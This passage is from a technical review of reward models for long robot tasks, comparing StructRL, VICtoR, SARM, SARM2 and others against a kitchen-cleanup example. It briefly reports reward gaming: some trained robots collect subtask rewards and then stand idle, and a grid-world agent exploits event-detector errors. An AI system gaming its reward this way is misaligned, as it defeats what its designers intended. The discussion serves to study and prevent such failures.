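where T is the number of batches since the last rewarded subtask (or since the start, for the first one) and T_d is a reference duration from the demonstrations. Yin and colleagues set β to 0.6. A subtask that takes exactly the reference time earns 0.3, one done in half the time earns 0.4, and one that takes twice as long earns 0.2. Completing the whole task earns a further 2.0.

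In their simulated kitchens, the default division averages only 2.4 subtasks per task. Together these are worth about 0.7 at the demonstrators' pace, much less than the reward for finishing the task. The twelve subtasks of the kitchen clean-up would be worth 3.6, so a robot could earn more from the subtasks than from finishing the task.

### Results in simulation

Yin and colleagues compared StructRL with three other reinforcement-learning methods on the sixteen RoboCasa365 tasks. All four started from the same policies and had the same number of practice attempts. The table shows success rates in per cent for StructRL and for the best of the other three methods in each column. The longest tasks take 1,400 to 2,900 steps.

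| Training | GR00T-N1.5, all tasks | GR00T-N1.5, longest | π0.5, all tasks | π0.5, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 38.6 | 27.9 | 39.3 | 32.9 |
| Best competitor | 41.5 | 30.6 | 41.9 | 35.8 |
| StructRL | 49.1 | 37.6 | 45.8 | 39.4 |

Three repeated evaluations gave nearly the same result for GR00T-N1.5, with StructRL at 49.2% and the best competitor at 42.1%. In these evaluations, sparse-reward training no longer appeared to harm this policy on the longest tasks, where average success was 26.6% before training and 27.8% after. But the evaluations retested already trained policies, so they don't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated.

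The gains don't extend far beyond the training tasks. On sixteen long tasks not used in training, StructRL raised the GR00T-N1.5 policy's success rate from 3.5% to 4.8%.

To see what each part of the reward contributed, the researchers added the components one at a time for GR00T-N1.5, on RoboCasa365 and on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten tabletop tasks of up to 550 steps. The results are again success rates in per cent.

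| Reward | RoboCasa365 | LIBERO-Long |
|---|---|---|
| Whole task only | 41.3 | 91.2 |
| Plus 0.3 per subtask, in any order | 47.4 | 94.7 |
| Plus the pace formula | 47.9 | 95.9 |
| Plus prerequisites | 49.2 | 96.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from rewarding subtasks at all. Enforcing their order adds 1.3 points on one benchmark and 0.5 on the other, which is about the size of the variation between evaluations. But these tasks have little order to enforce. In six of the sixteen default RoboCasa365 divisions, all the subtasks are in a single group, so the prerequisite rule has no effect. The kitchen clean-up gives the robot many more chances to do something too early, so order would probably matter more there, though nobody has tested this.

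The number of subtasks had a larger effect. Success rose from 40.2% with no subtask rewards to 45.9% with an average of one per task and 50.4% with five. It then fell to 44.1% with fourteen and 37.6% with fifty-two, which is worse than rewarding only the whole task. Two further experiments help explain the decline. With five subtasks per task, moving the tests earlier in the same movements, by about three batches on average, reduced success from 50.4% to 47.4%. With fourteen, capping the total subtask reward raised success from 44.1% to 47.7%. A twelve-subtask clean-up would probably need such a cap, although its subtasks would be farther apart in time than those in the experiment.

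Subtask rewards can be too small as well. With β at 0.2, success was 40.0%, no better than without them. It was 49.0% with β at 1.0 and 46.5% at 2.0. Using a much smaller language model, Qwen3.5-9B, to divide the tasks also lowered success, to 45.7%.

Yin and colleagues also trained policies with Robometer, a reward model that estimates progress from camera images. On LIBERO-Long, GR00T-N1.5 and π0.5 both started at 90.6%. Robometer raised them to 94.2% and 93.0% respectively, and StructRL raised them to 96.6% and 96.2%. Robometer had an advantage because its training data included these tasks, but StructRL had a bigger one because it read the true positions of objects from the simulator. The comparison therefore doesn't show that rewarding subtasks is better than estimating progress when both depend on cameras. There is no such comparison on the longer RoboCasa365 tasks.

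Under some policies trained with StructRL, the robot collected the subtask rewards and then stood still until time ran out. The pace formula makes the next subtask worth less the longer the robot waits, but doesn't penalise a robot that never attempts it.

### Ordered groups in the kitchen

Ordered groups are simpler than a task graph, but they can't express every set of prerequisites. A language model might divide the kitchen clean-up as follows:

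1. Open the dishwasher and put the leftovers in the fridge.
2. Load the six dishes and add detergent.
3. Close the dishwasher and wipe the counter.
4. Start the dishwasher.

This allows 2 × 7! × 2 = 20,160 orders, about 13% of the 156,960 valid ones. A robot that loads the dishes before putting the leftovers away gets no reward for the dishes at the time, although the leftovers have nothing to do with the dishwasher. Moving the leftovers to the second group allows 8! × 2 = 80,640 orders, or 51%. No grouping allows more, because a task graph can let the robot put the leftovers away either before it opens the dishwasher or long after, but a grouping can't allow both.

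StructRL already converts its groups into a list of prerequisites for each subtask before computing any reward. If the language model wrote those lists directly, the same reward formula would work for every valid order.

If the robot finishes a subtask before its prerequisites and the program checks for the moment of completion, the subtask never counts, and everything that depends on it also goes unrewarded. A program that checks the current state instead will count the subtask as soon as its prerequisites count. Most of the tests that Yin and colleagues describe check the current state, such as whether an object is in a bowl, so leftovers put away early would still earn their reward later.

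The late reward can be too generous, though. Suppose the robot wipes the counter around the last dirty plate, then loads the plate. If the plate was the last prerequisite and the program still has the wiping on record, the wiping earns its reward as soon as the plate is loaded. T is close to zero, so the reward is close to the maximum of 0.6, which is more than the robot would normally get for wiping at the right time. Starting T when the robot finishes wiping wouldn't help, because the wiping came too early to be useful. The test would have to check that the robot wiped the counter after loading the last dish.

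Prerequisites also make a missed detection more harmful. If the program doesn't detect that the dishwasher is open, it gives no reward for opening it or for any subtask that depends on its being open. Even a robot that does everything correctly would then be rewarded for only one of the twelve subtasks, the leftovers. It would still get the 2.0 for the whole task if a separate test detected that the task was complete.

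Some of these misses can be corrected later. A plate in the rack proves that the dishwasher was open, so the program could mark the opening as complete when it detects the plate. This works only when the order is physically necessary, and a closed door doesn't prove that all six dishes are inside because the robot can close it without loading them all.

### Two different clocks

The pace formula has a less obvious problem when several subtasks are available at once. T starts at the last rewarded subtask, but T_d starts when the demonstrator had completed all the subtask's prerequisites, so T_d includes the time the demonstrator spent on the other available subtasks. The two starting points are the same when only one subtask is available at a time.

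Suppose each kitchen subtask takes 100 seconds and demonstrators load the six dishes and the detergent in random order. On average, they then finish loading a given plate 400 seconds after its prerequisites are done, so its T_d is 400 seconds. A robot that loads the plate in 100 seconds earns 0.6/(1 + 100/400) = 0.48. Starting the dishwasher, the only subtask in its group, earns 0.30 if it also takes 100 seconds. The robot could take 400 seconds to load the plate and still earn 0.30.

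The effect is stronger for subtasks that can be done at any time. Putting the leftovers away has no prerequisites, so its T_d runs from the start of the demonstration. If the demonstrators usually finish it after fifteen minutes, a robot that spends five minutes on it earns 0.45, and one that takes 100 seconds earns 0.54. The mismatch never reduces the reward, because the robot can't have completed the last rewarded subtask before the last prerequisite. But it weakens the incentive to work quickly on the subtasks that the robot is free to schedule.

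Grouping can even make T_d meaningless. If the leftovers are in the first group but the demonstrators put them away last, the timing for each dish starts after the dish is already in the rack.

These durations matter for training. When Yin and colleagues replaced T_d with an equal share of the time limit for every subtask, success on RoboCasa365 fell from 49.2% to 43.1%, below the 47.4% from a fixed reward per subtask with no prerequisites. Measuring T_d from the demonstrator's previous completed subtask would make the two clocks match, but no one has tested this variant. The default divisions use small groups, so the mismatch probably had little effect on the published results.

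### Detecting completion on a real robot

Yin and colleagues tested StructRL only in simulation, where training on RoboCasa365 took 51,200 attempts. At twenty minutes each, those attempts would take a single real robot almost two years of continuous work. A real version would have to learn from far fewer attempts and detect completion without the simulator's data.

One option is to train a completion detector for the particular task. *SeqVLA* (2025), which packs salad and candy with a real robot, trains the policy to recognise when a subtask is complete as well as to predict actions. For this training, people labelled every frame of the subtask demonstrations as before or after completion. This suits a fixed list of subtasks, but someone has to label new videos whenever the list changes.

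A general VLM needs no new labels. In *MobiAgent* (2026), a VLM judges the current subtask from recent camera frames, the width of the gripper's opening and the recent motion of the arm and base. The gripper and motion readings help when the images are unclear. For example, a gripper that has closed around something stops before its fingers meet. The VLM's instructions also rule out some easy mistakes, such as treating contact with a control as proof that the robot has operated it. For the kitchen, a switch on the dishwasher door and a signal that the machine is running would be more reliable than either approach for those two subtasks.

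Accuracy varies widely in recent tests of VLM detectors. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) fine-tuned an open VLM on about 52,600 robot recordings to judge whether an attempt succeeded. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested thirteen detectors on 2,197 attempts from fourteen sources. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing scores 50%.

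| Detector | Test | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | Familiar robot | 95.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Familiar robot | 93.3% |
| RoboJev | Unfamiliar labs and robots | 78.2% |
| RoboJev before fine-tuning | Unfamiliar labs and robots | 79.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | FailBench average | 77% |
| Best of thirteen | FailBench, assembly with small parts | 60% |

"Familiar" here means familiar to RoboJev, whose training included other recordings of the same robot. GPT-6 Astra also received only four frames of each attempt, while RoboJev received ten, plus any available final views from other cameras. Chen looked at the test sets while developing RoboJev, so its scores may be somewhat inflated. FailBench doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or other models of its generation, which might do better than Gemini 3 Flash.

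Fine-tuning helped only on the familiar robot, where RoboJev's base model scored 88.1%. Navasardyan and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. They could compare five specialised detectors with their base models, and all five did worse. A detector that works well in the lab where it was trained may therefore be much less accurate elsewhere.

Detection accuracy depends more on what the detector has to see than on the type of robot. In FailBench, accuracy was high when the outcome depended on which object had moved, and close to guessing when it depended on whether two parts were in contact. A VLM could probably tell whether a plate is in the rack, but it would have more trouble telling whether the dishwasher door has latched. The models also tended to report success when the evidence was ambiguous. When subtasks have prerequisites, a false report of success earns an undeserved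 reward and also makes later subtasks eligible. If the detector mistakes a plate behind the sink for one in the rack, the robot can earn a reward for closing the door while the plate is still outside.

Better images help a little. Gemini 3 Flash's average rose from 77.3% to 79.7% when Navasardyan and colleagues had it first find the relevant part of the image and then judge a close-up. The close-ups corrected 223 mistakes but introduced 160 new ones. A majority vote among the three best detectors reached only 78%, at about three times the cost. Using several frames works better than using one. RoboJev was much worse at telling successes from failures in unfamiliar settings when it had only the last frame.

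Some recordings don't show clearly whether the robot succeeded. One person labelled 200 videos from public robot datasets for Chen and couldn't decide in 65 of them. RoboJev was right on 93.3% of the other 135, but that figure doesn't measure how it handles the unclear ones. A reward for real robots needs an "unknown" verdict for such cases, and perhaps a second camera.

### Many verdicts in one attempt

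These accuracies are for single verdicts, usually on a short attempt at one task, but the kitchen task requires at least twelve verdicts. *Score the Steps, Not Just the Goal* (ElMallah, Chhajer and Lee, 2025) proposes measuring both the accuracy for each subtask and the share of attempts in which every subtask verdict is correct. If errors are independent, a detector with RoboJev's 95.2% accuracy would get all twelve verdicts right in 55% of attempts, and one with 78.2% accuracy would do so in 5%.

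Prerequisites make missed completions more harmful, because one miss can block several rewards. The next table shows the average number of the twelve subtasks that would earn a reward in a flawless attempt. It assumes that each subtask is judged once, that misses are independent, and that they are not corrected later.

| Completions detected | No prerequisites | Task graph | Four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
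| 95% | 11.4 | 10.1 | 9.6 |
| 78% | 9.4 | 6.1 | 5.1 |

The losses fall mainly on the last subtasks. With 78% detection and the four groups, starting the dishwasher would earn a reward in only 5% of flawless attempts. StructRL's prerequisites raised success by only about one point with perfect detection, so they could easily do more harm than good with a poor detector.

Merler, Dainese and colleagues (2025) show in *ViPlan* how such errors build up in a related problem. They had VLMs answer yes-or-no questions about the scene before and after every action, and gave the answers to a planning program. In a simulated household, this solved 5% of the tasks, compared with 34% when the VLMs chose the actions themselves. With coloured blocks on a table, where the questions were easier to answer from the image, the planner solved 46%, compared with 9% when the VLMs chose the actions. The household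 result is optimistic in one respect, because the simulator supplied the facts about anything out of view.

Checking repeatedly would catch many missed completions. A plate stays in the rack, so a detector that misses it once can find it a moment later. But repeated checks also allow more false alarms. With a check every sixteen steps, a 100-second subtask is checked about 62 times. If each check has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting completion, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. Requiring two positive detections in a row would reduce it to under 1% if the errors were independent, but they usually aren't, since the same misleading view can last for many frames.

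A policy in training may also learn to cause these errors. In *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022), an agent digging for gold in a simple grid world exploited mistakes in the event detector by digging repeatedly in the same square. An estimate that accounted for how events depend on one another over time was much more robust. Counting an event as true above a certain probability worked only while no error was large enough to cross the threshold.

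*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) reports that the vast majority of related reward machine methods don't consider errors in the labelling function. More recently, in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac (2026) learned the machine itself from unreliable event records, giving priority to the least uncertain ones. The resulting policies performed about as well as those trained with handmade machines. A kitchen robot could similarly store the probability that each subtask is finished, instead of a yes or no, and revise it as new images arrive.

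## Estimating the current subtask and the progress within it

A completion detector gives the robot no feedback between completions, which in the kitchen clean-up are about 100 seconds apart. A hierarchical reward model fills that gap by also estimating progress within the current subtask. The usual way to combine the two estimates is

y = α₁ + … + αₖ₋₁ + αₖτ,

where y is progress through the whole task, k is the position of the current subtask on the list, and τ is progress within it, from 0 to 1. Each α is one subtask's share of the task, and the shares add up to 1. If all K subtasks have equal shares, the formula becomes y = (k − 1 + τ)/K.

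Splitting the estimate into the current subtask k and the progress within it makes learning easier, because the model chooses k from a short list and only has to learn what progress looks like within one subtask at a time.

### One frame of the kitchen clean-up

Suppose the robot has opened the dishwasher and loaded one dish, and is now carrying the second dish towards the rack. Loading the second dish is the third of twelve subtasks, and the robot is about halfway through it. With equal shares, the correct score is (2 + 0.5)/12, or about 0.21. The next table shows the error when the model gets one of the two estimates wrong. Errors are in subtask units, meaning the error in y multiplied by the number of subtasks, so an error of 1 is one whole subtask.

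| Model's estimate | Score | Error in subtask units |
|---|---|---|
| Second dish, half loaded (correct) | 0.21 | 0 |
| Second dish, fully loaded | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Third dish, half loaded | 0.29 | 1 |
| Fifth dish, half loaded | 0.46 | 3 |

An error in τ can shift the progress estimate by at most one subtask unit, but an error in k can shift it by many. Mistaking the second dish for the fifth credits the robot with five minutes of work it hasn't done. This mistake is easy to make because only the number of dishes in the rack and on the counter differs, and the arm may block the view of either place.

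An error in k near the boundary between two subtasks can have little effect on the score. The end of the second dish and the start of the third both score 0.25, so a model that switches slightly early or late still gives nearly the right score, as long as τ is close to 0 when it switches early and close to 1 when it switches late.

A consistent mistake also does less damage than an intermittent one, because policies learn from changes in the score. If the model mistakes the second dish for the fifth throughout, the score still rises by the right amount as the plate goes in. If it makes that mistake only briefly, the score jumps by 0.25 and then falls back. At a normal pace, the robot gains only about 0.0007 in 25 steps at 30 steps a second, so the jump equals about 360 such gains. Even a slip of one subtask equals about 120 of them.

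The model could instead average the score over all plausible subtasks. If it can't distinguish the six dishes at all, the averaged score rises from 0.29 to 0.38 while the robot loads a dish, then drops back to 0.29 when the robot reaches for the next. The score then shows progress on each dish, but not how many dishes the robot has loaded.

### From supplied stages to object states

An early version of the two-level design is *DrS*, in which Mu and colleagues set the reward to k + ⅓ tanh(Dₖ), where k is the current stage and Dₖ is a classifier that learns to separate attempts that got past stage k from those that didn't. The second term stays between −⅓ and ⅓, so a later stage always scores higher than an earlier one, but the simulator has to supply k. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2025) presents REDS, which infers k by finding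 the written subtask description that best matches the recent images. On a real furniture-assembly task, 150 practice attempts with REDS raised the average number of completed subtasks from 1.10 to 2.45. With DrS and a person identifying the subtasks, the average rose only from 1.05 to 1.10. Kim and colleagues warn that REDS may give the wrong reward when two subtasks have similar images and similar descriptions, as the second and fifth dishes do.

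*VICtoR* (Hung, Lo and colleagues, 2024) identifies the stage from the state of each object. In the paper's example, the instruction is "move the block into the closed drawer", and a model that compares the whole image with it will reward the robot for carrying the block towards the drawer even though the drawer is still shut. VICtoR avoids this with three levels: stage, motion and progress.

Before training, GPT-4 divides the task into stages. For each stage, it lists the state each object should be in and the motions the robot has to make. Here the stages are opening the drawer (reach the handle, pull) and moving the block (reach it, lift it, carry it over the drawer, put it down). During an attempt, an object detector crops the drawer and the block from the camera image, and a classifier identifies the state of each. A closed drawer matches only the opening stage, so the model checks only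 for motions in that stage and doesn't count carrying the block as progress.

A second network compares the image with the description of each motion in the stage and picks the closest. If the match is poor, it assumes the first motion. It also estimates progress within the motion, and VICtoR combines everything into

φ = 36 × (number of earlier motions) + progress,

where 36 is roughly the range of the progress term. The reward at each step is the change in φ.

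On the drawer-and-block task, policies trained with VICtoR succeeded 30.6% of the time in simulation. Policies trained with a sparse reward, a reward for each new stage, or either of two earlier learned rewards had a 0% success rate. Hung and colleagues added VICtoR's three levels one at a time on an easier task, opening a box and picking up a block.

| Reward levels | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
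| Stage | 22.8% |
| Stage and motion | 29.7% |
| Stage, motion and progress | 96.4% |

This is the clearest evidence that progress within a subtask can matter a lot. But it comes from one simulated task with three training runs, and the simulator located the objects instead of the detector. The policies were also trained from scratch. Progress rewards added little in the *AtomicRL* experiments, where the policies already succeeded most of the time without them.

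Object states would help with the dishwasher door, which looks the same before the robot opens it and after the robot closes it. When the door is closed, the task is at its start if dirty dishes are on the counter and near its end if they are gone. But every object must match the list exactly, or VICtoR defaults to the first stage. The kitchen task graph allows 38 combinations of finished subtasks when the dishes are interchangeable, and a single ordered list contains only 13 of them. If a robot put the leftovers away first, VICtoR would report the first stage until the object states matched the list again. If the model misjudged one object near the end, φ would also fall almost to its starting value. The robot would then receive a large penalty, followed by an equally large bonus once the model classified the object correctly.

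### How SARM estimates progress

SARM, the reward model of Chen and colleagues, learns to recognise subtasks from labelled video, without a list of object states. Its input is the first frame of the attempt and eight recent frames taken one second apart, all from a camera above the table. The first frame lets the model compare the current scene with the starting one, for example by the number of dishes on the counter.

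The model works in four steps:

1. CLIP, which stays fixed during training, converts each image into an embedding.
2. A transformer, a neural network that relates the items in a sequence to one another, combines the nine embeddings. Only the first frame carries a position marker, which makes it harder for the model to rely on elapsed time.
3. The stage estimator gives each subtask a probability, and SARM selects the most likely one.
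4. The progress estimator, a similar network, receives that choice along with the images and outputs τ. SARM then computes y with the formula at the start of this section.

The training labels come from people, who marked where each subtask begins and ends in 700 demonstrations of T-shirt folding. They used five subtasks for 500 of the demonstrations and eight for the other 200. They discarded any demonstration that lacked one of the subtasks and left out those with a serious mistake. SARM sets each share α to the average fraction of the time that the subtask took:

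| Subtask | Share of the time |
|---|---|
| Grab the T-shirt | 5% |
| Move it to the centre | 5% |
| Flatten it | 25% |
| Fold it | 55% |
| Put it in the corner | 10% |

A newly flattened shirt therefore always gets the label 0.35, however long the flattening took. The two kitchen runs whose elapsed-time labels were 0.40 and 0.64 after the sixth dish would also get the same label at that point. If they were the whole dataset, that label would be their average, 0.52.

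Within a subtask, the label still rises evenly with time, so it has the same defect as before on a smaller scale, though folding alone makes up more than half of the task. Shares based on time also undervalue quick subtasks, a problem that equal shares would fix. For example, pressing the dishwasher's start button would have a share of less than 0.001, so the score would hardly show whether the robot had pressed it.

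The more serious problem for the kitchen is that the formula treats everything earlier on the list as finished. Suppose the robot begins with the leftovers, which are eleventh on the list. If SARM correctly recognises the subtask when the robot is halfway through it, the score is (10 + 0.5)/12, or 0.88, although the robot has done only about 0.04 of the work. When the robot then turns to the dishwasher door, the score falls to nearly zero. Adding up the shares of only the finished subtasks would avoid this, but it requires a record of them that goes back more than eight seconds.

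Spacing the frames further apart doesn't solve the problem. When Chen and colleagues took the eight recent frames two seconds apart, SARM evaluated 28 of 36 attempts correctly, down from 35.

Those 36 attempts were made on a real robot and split evenly among successes, partial successes and failures. An attempt counted as a predicted success if its final score was above 0.8 and its average over the last third was above 0.6. The average score over the whole attempt separated partial successes from failures. ReWiND, an earlier model trained on elapsed-time labels, classified 27 correctly. The published figures for REDS and VICtoR contradict each other. The breakdown by category gives 27 and 15 correct, respectively, but the overall scores imply 21 and 18. SARM is well ahead on either count. The paper recommends feeding SARM the robot's joint positions, but its table shows 31 correct classifications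 with them and 35 without.

SARM's advantage over ReWiND was much smaller on unloading dishes from a rack, the task most like loading a dishwasher. SARM classified 30 of 36 attempts correctly and ReWiND 28. But SARM's estimates stayed steady in an example where the robot spent just over a minute and a half unloading eight dishes in a row, while ReWiND's score in the same comparison never passed 0.75. SARM's steadiness is encouraging for repeated subtasks, at least when an overhead camera shows the remaining dishes.

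### Using the score to choose what to copy

Chen and colleagues used SARM mainly to improve behaviour cloning. They compare the score at each point in a demonstration with the score 25 actions later, a little under a second. If it rises by more than 0.01, that piece of the demonstration gets a weight of 1, and if it falls, the weight is 0. For a rise of r between those limits, the weight is

w = (r − μ + 2σ)/(4σ), limited to between 0 and 1,

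where μ is the average change so far and σ its standard deviation. A piece with average progress gets a weight of 0.5. The policy then copies each piece in proportion to its weight, so it can learn from the good parts of a slow demonstration and ignore the fumbling.

This made a large difference in T-shirt folding. All four policies in the table started from the same VLA, and the robot had three minutes for a flat shirt and five for a crumpled one.

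| Training | Starting flat | Starting crumpled |
|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations, plain cloning | 1/12 | 0/12 |
| Demonstrations under two minutes, plain cloning | 7/12 | 0/12 |
| All demonstrations, weighted by ReWiND | 6/12 | 3/12 |
| All demonstrations, weighted by SARM | 10/12 | 8/12 |

Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between eight successes and none. The gap between SARM and ReWiND is less certain, since a difference as large as eight against three would arise by chance about one time in ten.

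The weighting would be harder to use in the kitchen. Its threshold, a gain of 0.01 in 25 actions, corresponds to finishing the whole task in about 83 seconds. A steady twenty-minute clean-up gains 0.0007 in the same number of actions, so almost nothing would get full weight. If the threshold were lowered to match, the model would have to detect changes fourteen times smaller. SARM's typical error on T-shirt demonstrations is about 0.09 of the task. Much of that error probably cancels when the model compares two moments less than a second apart, but nearly all of it would have to cancel for the model to detect such small changes.

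### Action types that many tasks share

SARM's subtasks are specific to one task, so a model that can recognise "flatten the T-shirt" doesn't help with wiping a whiteboard. *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the subtasks with 21 types of action, such as picking, placing, pouring, inserting and folding, and adds a null class for everything else. The 21 types account for more than 90% of the time in 200 hours of recordings from 100 tasks.

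The action classifier's inputs are the robot's joint positions and about six seconds of recent video, as six frames from each of three cameras. Its training data had three hours of examples for each class. A separate value network then estimates progress from the same recent frames, the first frame of the attempt, the task name and the predicted action type.

The value network ends in ten small networks called experts. The action types fall into eight groups, each with its own gate that picks two experts at every step. Progress in inserting a plate into a rack looks different from progress in folding a sleeve, and the gates let different experts specialise in each.

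SARM2 also drops the formula that adds up subtasks. Its value network directly predicts the normalised remaining time,

−(T − t)/T,

which rises from −1 at the start of a demonstration of length T to 0 at the end. Chen and colleagues found this target easier to fine-tune on attempts of different lengths. But −(T − t)/T is equal to t/T − 1, which is the elapsed-time label shifted down by one. The two kitchen runs at the same point in the task would get −0.60 and −0.36, the same gap as before. SARM2 gives up the consistency of SARM's labels, and in exchange nobody has to mark subtask boundaries for each new task. It also has no fixed list, so putting the leftovers away first wouldn't automatically produce a score of 0.88.

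The next table gives the mean squared error on new human demonstrations of ten tasks, including folding, setting a table and putting away an umbrella. The last column converts this into a typical error for a task with twelve subtasks, assuming the model did equally well on such a task.

| Model | Mean squared error | Typical error in subtask units |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer, fine-tuned on these tasks | 0.043 | 2.5 |
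| ReWiND | 0.036 | 2.3 |
| SARM2 without action types, one gate | 0.034 | 2.2 |
| SARM2 with action types, one gate | 0.026 | 1.9 |
| Full SARM2 | 0.020 | 1.7 |

Removing the action classifier, which also removes the separate gates, raises the error from 0.020 to 0.034. Predicting the action type accounts for the improvement from 0.034 to 0.026, and the gates account for the rest. Over all ten tasks, the error is 44% lower than ReWiND's. The paper's headline claim of an 80% reduction roughly fits only the five more familiar tasks, where the error fell from ReWiND's 0.026 to 0.006. If the correct answers in this test are normalised remaining times, as in training, some of the error comes from differences in pace that no model could predict.

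The classifier identifies the correct action type 85% of the time overall. Its accuracy is above 97% for folding clothes, but 79% for putting plates in a dish rack, 71% for setting a table and 58% for the umbrella. An error does less harm than in SARM because it affects the score only through the value network, rather than shifting the score by a whole subtask's share.

Correctly identifying the current subtask also gives less information about overall progress when subtasks repeat. The robot picks up and inserts the second plate with the same two actions as the fifth, so the value network has to infer from the images how many plates are done. It may be doing this fairly well. The dish-rack task usually involves five to ten plates and belongs to the familiar group, where the typical error is 0.08, which is less than one plate out of eight. But that figure is an average over five tasks, and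 the rack and remaining plates are on a table in front of the cameras. A plate behind a dishwasher door would be harder to count, and a longer record of the attempt, such as the execution memory in *RoboLongR*, could help.

### Learning from the robot's own attempts

SPIRAL is the training loop that Chen and colleagues built around SARM2. It works as follows:

1. Train a VLA by cloning demonstrations, and record 50 to 100 of its rollouts.
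2. Have people divide those rollouts into segments and label each one as fast progress, slow progress, adjustment or mistake. Fine-tune SARM2 on the result, mixed with half of its original training data.
3. Meanwhile, use the original SARM2 to score the demonstrations, and train a small network that corrects the VLA's actions.
4. Run the corrected policy for 50 to 100 attempts, score them with the fine-tuned SARM2 and train the correction again. Repeat.

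Labelling the 100 rollouts takes two to three hours and happens only once. The rollouts come from the weakest policy because it makes the widest range of mistakes. After the labelling, a person only has to reset the scene and watch for danger. The correction network learns from SARM2's reward at each step and from a reward for the whole attempt, which is larger when the robot succeeds quickly.

The next table compares policies trained on demonstrations with policies after three rounds of practice. The time limit was two minutes for flat shorts and the whiteboard, and four minutes for crumpled shorts.

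| Training | Flat shorts | Crumpled shorts | Whiteboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 1/12 | 0/12 | 4/20 |
| Cloning weighted by SARM2 | 6/12 | 5/12 | 10/20 |
| SPIRAL, demonstrations only | 7/12 | 4/12 | 10/20 |
| Practice with a sparse reward | 7/12 | 2/12 | 11/20 |
| Practice with fine-tuned Robometer | 10/12 | 5/12 | 13/20 |
| Practice with SARM2 | 12/12 | 8/12 | 18/20 |

The paper reports that SPIRAL raised success from 58% to 100% on folding shorts that start flat and from 50% to 90% on cleaning a whiteboard. The lower figures are for the policy SPIRAL had already trained on demonstrations. Plain cloning reached 8% and 20%, respectively. Before any practice, weighted cloning did about as well as reinforcement learning, so most of SPIRAL's advantage over weighted cloning comes from the practice.

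All three practice policies started from the same checkpoint, so the comparison between rewards is fairly well controlled. Over the three tests, SARM2's policy succeeded in 38 of 44 trials, Robometer's in 28 and the sparse-reward policy in 20. SARM2's policy beat Robometer's in every test, though no single gap is large enough to be convincing. The trials don't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

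Identifying the current subtask as flattening shorts doesn't help the robot choose its next pull if the estimate of progress within that subtask is poor. Chen and colleagues explain that SARM2 often can't detect whether a heavily crumpled pair has become slightly flatter, so the reward stays level or fluctuates at random during the first few attempts at flattening.

The one-time labels can also express preferences about how the robot works. In some early whiteboard rollouts, the robot gripped the lower bar of the stand, so the board tilted with every wipe. The board was still getting cleaner, but the annotators labelled those segments as adjustment, with zero reward. The trained policy stopped using that grip. A kitchen robot could learn in the same way not to hold plates over the edge of the counter.

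### What a new task requires

The designs differ in how much work they need before they can score a new task.

| Design | What carries over | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| DrS | The reward, for new objects in the same kind of task | Stage tests, and a classifier for each stage |
| REDS | The reward model, for closely related tasks | Demonstrations divided into subtasks |
| VICtoR | Known motions and object states, in new combinations | Clips of any new motion, with object-state labels |
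| SARM | The pretrained image network | A subtask list, labelled demonstrations and both estimators |
| SARM2 | The action classifier | Demonstrations for the value network, and labelled rollouts for SPIRAL |

VICtoR can score a new task without further training if it has already been trained on all the motions involved. GPT-4 divided 48 of 50 randomly chosen tasks correctly, though it was given a complete list of the possible objects, states and motions. Each new motion needs its own training clips, and Hung and colleagues used 150 per motion. For the kitchen, the new motions would include opening the dishwasher, pouring detergent and wiping.

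SARM needs the most labelling. Marking subtasks in 200 demonstrations of the twenty-minute clean-up would mean going through 67 hours of video. SARM2 avoids this, but its action types come from a two-armed robot at a table. A robot that carries leftovers to the fridge has to move around, and Chen and colleagues say that a mobile robot would need a new set of actions and a retrained classifier.

A system that assigns the subtasks itself doesn't have to identify the current one from observations alone. In *Reasoning on Call* (2026), a monitor built on Robometer estimates progress in the active subtask, requests a move to the next one and proposes what it should be. A reasoning agent reviews the request before the plan changes. In the kitchen example, such a system would have a record that it had sent the robot to load the second dish, so it wouldn't confuse that dish with the fifth. If the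 agent wrongly accepted a dish as loaded, however, every later score would be based on the wrong position in the task.

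## Training one reward model for many tasks, including failures and recoveries

A general reward model is trained once on recordings of many tasks and then scores a new task from its written description. For the kitchen clean-up, this could save someone from labelling many hours of video. But most of the available recordings show short, successful tasks, while the clean-up lasts twenty minutes and the robot will often drop a plate. The evidence so far is that training on short tasks helps, but a model still needs some examples of the long task to score it well.

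### General models and their training videos

For *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained VLMs to score videos of whole attempts from 1 to 5. The training set has 45,000 scored attempts, and many of the failures were made from successful videos. Some videos were cut off early, and others were paired with an instruction they don't fulfil, such as "load the cup" for a robot loading a plate. In simulation, policies learned faster from a model trained to score progress than from one trained to judge only success or failure. But the model gives its score only at the end of the attempt, and Lee and colleagues claim an advantage over larger VLMs only for short tasks.

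In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a VLM on about a million recordings to estimate progress and success at every frame, so it can give feedback during an attempt. They also trained it to predict which of two videos shows the task done better. These comparisons let it learn from failed attempts that nobody has scored, because a successful attempt should rank above a failed one. They then tested how well its scores ranked failed, partial and successful attempts from unfamiliar labs, where 1 is perfect agreement with the correct order and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.31 when the model was trained on progress labels alone, 0.54 with comparisons added, and 0.64 with real failures added as well.

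*ProcVLM* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to list the remaining actions before it estimates progress. For the training data, a large VLM divided about 400,000 recordings into subtasks. Longer subtasks get a larger share of the progress, within limits. In a task with twelve subtasks, each share is between 5% and 13%, so pressing the dishwasher's start button would count for at least 5%, compared with almost nothing under SARM's time-based shares. Within a subtask, the progress label rises with the amount of visible change, so it never falls, and a plate dropping to the floor increases it.

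| Model | What it predicts | Length of training recordings |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | One score from 1 to 5 for the attempt | Short tasks |
| Robometer | Progress and success at each frame, and the better of two attempts | At most 32 stored frames each |
| ProcVLM | Remaining actions, then progress | About 147 frames on average |

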